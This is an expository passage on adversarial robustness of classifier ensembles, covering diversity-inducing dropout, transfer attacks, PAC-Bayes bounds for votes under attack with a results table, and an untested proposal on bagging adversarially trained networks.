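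Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, use a form of dropout in which each network keeps units with a different range of activation strengths, so the networks learn to rely on different features. In ensembles of three, the share of test images on which some networks were right and others wrong rose from 19% to 26% on CIFAR-100 and from 26% to 46% on Tiny-ImageNet. This is only indirect evidence of robustness, because it measures disagreement on ordinary images, which can also rise when individual networks become less accurate. Wu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that differences between gradients do not prevent attacks from transferring unless the networks are also smooth, since a gradient describes the loss only close to the original input.

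Resistance to transferred attacks is a weak test of an ensemble, because an attacker who knows all the networks can search for a change to the input that fools most of them at once. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated in 2020 trained the members of an ensemble to make diverse predictions. The 2026 algorithms don't train for diversity and instead rely on random subsets of the data to make the models' mistakes differ.

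### Bounds that give usable numbers

PAC-Bayes bounds, the kind McAllester derived for dropout, can be much tighter for votes. They depend on how far the final voting weights are from weights fixed in advance. According to *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025), bounds based on the VC dimension are loose for ordinary votes because they include a penalty for every base model, even those that hardly affect the result.

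In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Viallard, Vidot and colleagues derived such bounds for votes under attack. They trained ensembles of decision trees on two-class tasks, using about 7,000 images to build the trees and another 5,000 to set the voting weights and compute the bound. They made perturbed images by attacking an initial version of the vote and adding a little random noise to the result. The table gives test errors and bounds for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 1.

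| Training | Error on the perturbed images | Bound, 95% confidence | Error under a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| Random noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

A bound of 6.5% is informative, but it covers only the average error on perturbations drawn in this particular way. Robust error is at least as high as that average, so the bound does not limit it. Viallard and colleagues describe their bounds as guarantees on robust error too, because the error under direct attack stayed below them, but that result covers only the attacks they ran. Their theorem linking the two errors contains an extra term that depends on the true worst perturbations, which nobody knows.

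Votes can also be combined with randomised smoothing. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for smoothed votes that accounts for the certified radius.

### An untested proposal

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of either 2026 algorithm with real adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether binomial bagging would make adversarially trained networks more robust on new data or reduce robust overfitting.

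Earlier evidence gives two reasons to doubt that bagging helps adversarially trained networks. Bagging usually makes deep ensembles less accurate than varying only the random seed does. Adversarial training also benefits greatly from more data, and binomial bagging gives each network only half of the training set. However, robust overfitting seems to come partly from memorising noise in particular training images. Networks trained on different halves of the data would memorise different noise, so a vote among them might cancel some of the damage.

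A fair test would compare the bagged ensemble with a seed-only ensemble and with one larger network, all using the same total computation, and would attack each ensemble's whole vote. The larger network matters because Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may help in a similar way to adding parameters, though they prove no equivalence.
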